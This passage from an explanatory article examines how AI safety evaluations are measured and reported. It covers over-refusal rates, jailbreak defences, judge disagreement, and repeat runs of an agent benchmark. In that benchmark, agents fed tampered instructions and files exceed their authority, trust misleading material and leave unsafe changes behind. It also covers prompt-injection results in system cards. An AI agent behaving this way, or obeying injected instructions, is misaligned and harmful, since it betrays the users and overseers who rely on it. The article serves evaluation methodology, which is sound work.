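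Some of their results are clear without a confidence interval, such as a rise in over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts from 2% to 74% in one version. Replacing one source of training responses with another cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, but that fall is not very convincing on its own, because over-refusal differed by as much as 8 points between seeds when the team compared two seeds for three other versions. The same replacement also cut over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4% in a second version, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

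A reader can use the number of prompts to calculate an interval of about 11% to 20% for the 15.2% figure. That interval leaves out variation between training runs, which only the second seed shows. López-Ávila and colleagues warn readers not to interpret small differences. They also disclose a detail of their scoring that few error bars would have shown. When one judge's output lacked the expected wording, their software counted the response as a non-refusal and kept no separate record.

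Yusuf and colleagues report standard deviations across seeds and, for some comparisons, paired intervals. One version of their safety method reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 51.7% to 42.7% on 100 requests. The standard deviations across three seeds were only 0.6 and 3.1 points, which could make the result look more precise than it is. The paired 95% interval for the reduction runs from 2.3 to 15.7 points and is the better measure for judging whether the method works.

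A larger problem in the same paper, which neither number measures, is that its two judges disagreed about whether a defence worked. Yusuf and colleagues used *HarmBench*'s classifier and Llama Guard. Under a different jailbreak and with no defence, the judges labelled 82.0% and 80.7% of responses unsafe, respectively. With one existing defence switched on, they labelled 33.3% and 84.0% unsafe. Anyone who had used only *HarmBench*'s classifier would have reported a very effective defence, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

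### Why agent tests are seldom repeated in full

Repeating an evaluation takes much more computing when the model is working as an agent. In *SkillSafetyBench*, the agent gets an ordinary task, but the instructions or files it will use have been tampered with. A program then checks whether the agent left evidence of unsafe behaviour. Testing all 155 cases once with nine combinations of agent software and model took 1,395 runs, and two more passes would have added 2,790. The team repeated only 60 cases twice more, all with Codex and GPT-5.4, which added 120 runs. It gave the number of runs and model calls as the reason for not repeating more.

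A single agent run can take dozens of steps. At each step the model reads the instructions, its earlier actions and their results. If every step adds the same amount of text, a model that takes 50 steps reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 times that amount in total. (Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, so the bill may grow more slowly.)

Long runs also have more chances to diverge. In a chat, a different token changes only the text that follows. An agent may also open a different file or run a different command, which changes what it reads next and sometimes the files themselves. If each of 50 steps had a 1% chance of going differently, 39% of reruns would depart from the original at some point.

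The repeated cases show how much this matters. The table gives the number of successful attacks among ten cases of each type.

| Type of failure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading material | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Running compromised software | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Producing corrupted outputs | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaving unsafe changes behind | 7 | 5 | 5 |
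| Relying on poisoned sources | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All 60 cases | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The team concludes that the overall rate is reasonably stable, and the totals support this. But although the first two runs had 25 successes each, two types gained a total of six successes and three types lost a total of six, so at least 12 of the 60 verdicts changed. Judge noise is an unlikely explanation, because fixed rules decide whether an attack succeeded.

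The main results come from single runs, so these repeats help a reader interpret them. With the Codex software, attacks succeeded in 69 of 155 cases on GPT-5.4 and in 65 on GPT-5.5. If verdicts changed as often across the full set as in the repeats, a rerun of GPT-5.4 would change at least 31 verdicts and typically shift the number of successful attacks by about 6. The difference of 4 between the models is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.5 is safer.

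Other differences are much too large to be noise of this kind. Attacks succeeded in 24 cases on Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code software, and in at least 52 cases on every other combination of model and software. The software also matters, since attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded in 78 cases with Codex and 52 with Claude Code. An agent result is therefore incomplete without the name of the software.

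The team also used the 60 cases to test a defence, a set of written safety instructions for the agent. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 in a single run of the defended agent. The defence probably helped, but a rerun typically changes the total by at least 3 or 4, so a second run would have been worthwhile. In another experiment, the team removed the tampered supporting files. Successful attacks in the 20 cases that depended on those files fell from an average of 11.3 to 1, which is much stronger evidence of an effect.

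The team ran all its repeats on one combination, so readers have to assume that the other eight vary about as much. Repeating 30 cases twice on each of two combinations would also have taken 120 runs and would have tested that assumption.

### What can be compared across system cards

AI companies publish system cards mainly to describe one model at the time of its release, and they revise their tests as models improve. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports that it removed prompts from a jailbreak test if all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently responded to them safely. Nearly every model was passing the full test, so the results no longer showed differences between models.

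The new test shows differences better, but its percentages mean something different. Suppose a test has 300 prompts, and every model is always safe on 240 of them. A model that gives 6 unsafe responses scores 98% on the full test and 90% on the other 60 prompts alone. A reader who compared the 90% with a score from an earlier card would think that safety had fallen sharply.

Filtering can also make older models look worse than they are if the evaluator uses the same responses to choose the prompts and to score the models. Suppose an old model has a 2% chance of complying with each of 300 prompts, and the evaluator keeps only the prompts with which it complied. About 6 prompts remain, and the model's failure rate on them is 100%. On a new run, it would respond safely to 98% of them on average. Collecting new responses after choosing the prompts removes this bias.

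On the filtered test, GPT-5.2's "thinking" version scored higher than its predecessor and its "instant" version scored lower. OpenAI investigated the lower score and attributed some of the errors to the judge and the rest to an apparent decline in performance on requests about illicit activity. Reading the failures is good practice, but reviewers should also read the predecessor's failures, because correcting the judge's mistakes for only one model favours that model.

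Anthropic also changes the tests in its system cards. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent will read) better than Sonnet 4.6, partly on the basis of a new benchmark. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a multi-turn test of election-related conversations, in which the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Both comparisons are useful because they put two models side by side, but readers can't use them to compare the new model with one that Anthropic tested only on the older set.

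As with Fable 5.1, the standing instructions on Anthropic's website improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, so a fair comparison with a competitor's figure uses the result from the matching setup. External benchmarks avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Such a benchmark can rank several companies' models if all of them faced the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

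The number of attempts can change what a success rate means. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm's blog, the card for Claude Fable 5 reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The next table shows what each rate would imply if it were a share of attempts and if it were a share of scenarios, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

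| | Fable 5 (0.41%) | Opus 4.8 (2.09%) |
|---|---|---|
| If the rate counts attempts: chance of at least one success in 200 | 56% | 99% |
| If the rate counts scenarios broken within 200 attempts: chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.002% | 0.01% |

Fable 5 looks about five times as safe on either reading, but a company deciding whether to let an agent work on untrusted code would care a great deal which is right. The 56% and 99% are upper limits if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The calculation also does not account for whatever an adaptive attacker learns from earlier failures.

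The ±0.73 points around Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate of 94.67% is just as ambiguous. It could be a 95% interval, which would take about 3,600 independent responses, or one standard error, which would take about 950.

Some statements in these documents give the direction of a change but not its size. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external attempts to break it. "Significantly" may not be meant in the statistical sense, and a reader cannot work out a rate from it.

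Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Six days later, it clarified which alignment evaluations it had built after training and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A public change log records both edits. Anyone who cites a figure from a card should give the date of the version they read.

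### Guidance and tools from public institutes

Official guidance is still mostly advice, and NIST cannot fine a company that ignores its draft on automated benchmark evaluations. In their report for NIST, Keller and colleagues distinguished performance on the tested questions from performance on similar questions. The three runs of 60 cases in *SkillSafetyBench* describe the first, and the resampling of prompts by Chen and colleagues describes the second.

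The UK AI Security Institute has made repeats easier by building them into Inspect, its open-source evaluation program. A setting called epochs controls how many times Inspect runs each prompt, and the default is one. With more than one, Inspect combines the scores for each prompt, and the evaluator can choose how.

Suppose a prompt gets 10 responses, of which 2 are unsafe, and an unsafe response scores 1.

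| How the evaluator combines the scores | Score for the prompt | What the average over all prompts estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (the default) | 0.2 | Single-response rate |
| Most common score | 0 | Share of prompts with mostly unsafe responses |
| Highest score | 1 | Any-of-10 rate |

Two evaluators could both report "10 epochs" and get very different percentages from identical responses if they combine the scores differently. A results table needs to state how the scores were combined as well as the number of epochs.

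### Cost, comparability and disclosure

Evaluators have good reason to run long agent tasks only once to save money, but little reason to do the same with chat tests. Five responses to each of 200 chat prompts make 1,000 responses, fewer than the 1,395 agent runs in *SkillSafetyBench*, and a chat response costs far less than an agent run. With a fixed budget, evaluators may still do better to add new prompts than to repeat the same ones, as the earlier calculations showed.

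Greedy decoding has lasted because it keeps new results comparable with old ones. A researcher who tests a new jailbreak on *HarmBench* wants to compare the result with older ones obtained by greedy decoding, and sampling would make the comparison unfair. The researcher could report both greedy and sampled results, since a greedy run adds only one response per prompt to a sampled test. Companies that replace a test can similarly run the previous model on the new version and the new model on the old one. Readers could then see how much of the change in score came from the test.

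Companies sometimes have good reason to keep attack prompts private. *JailbreakBench* notes that researchers have hesitated to release working prompts because others could misuse them, and developers could train their models on any prompts that become public. But a company can keep its prompts private and still publish how many there were, how many attempts it allowed per prompt, the decoding settings, the judge and the number of unsafe responses. Publishing those details would require no extra runs and give attackers little help.
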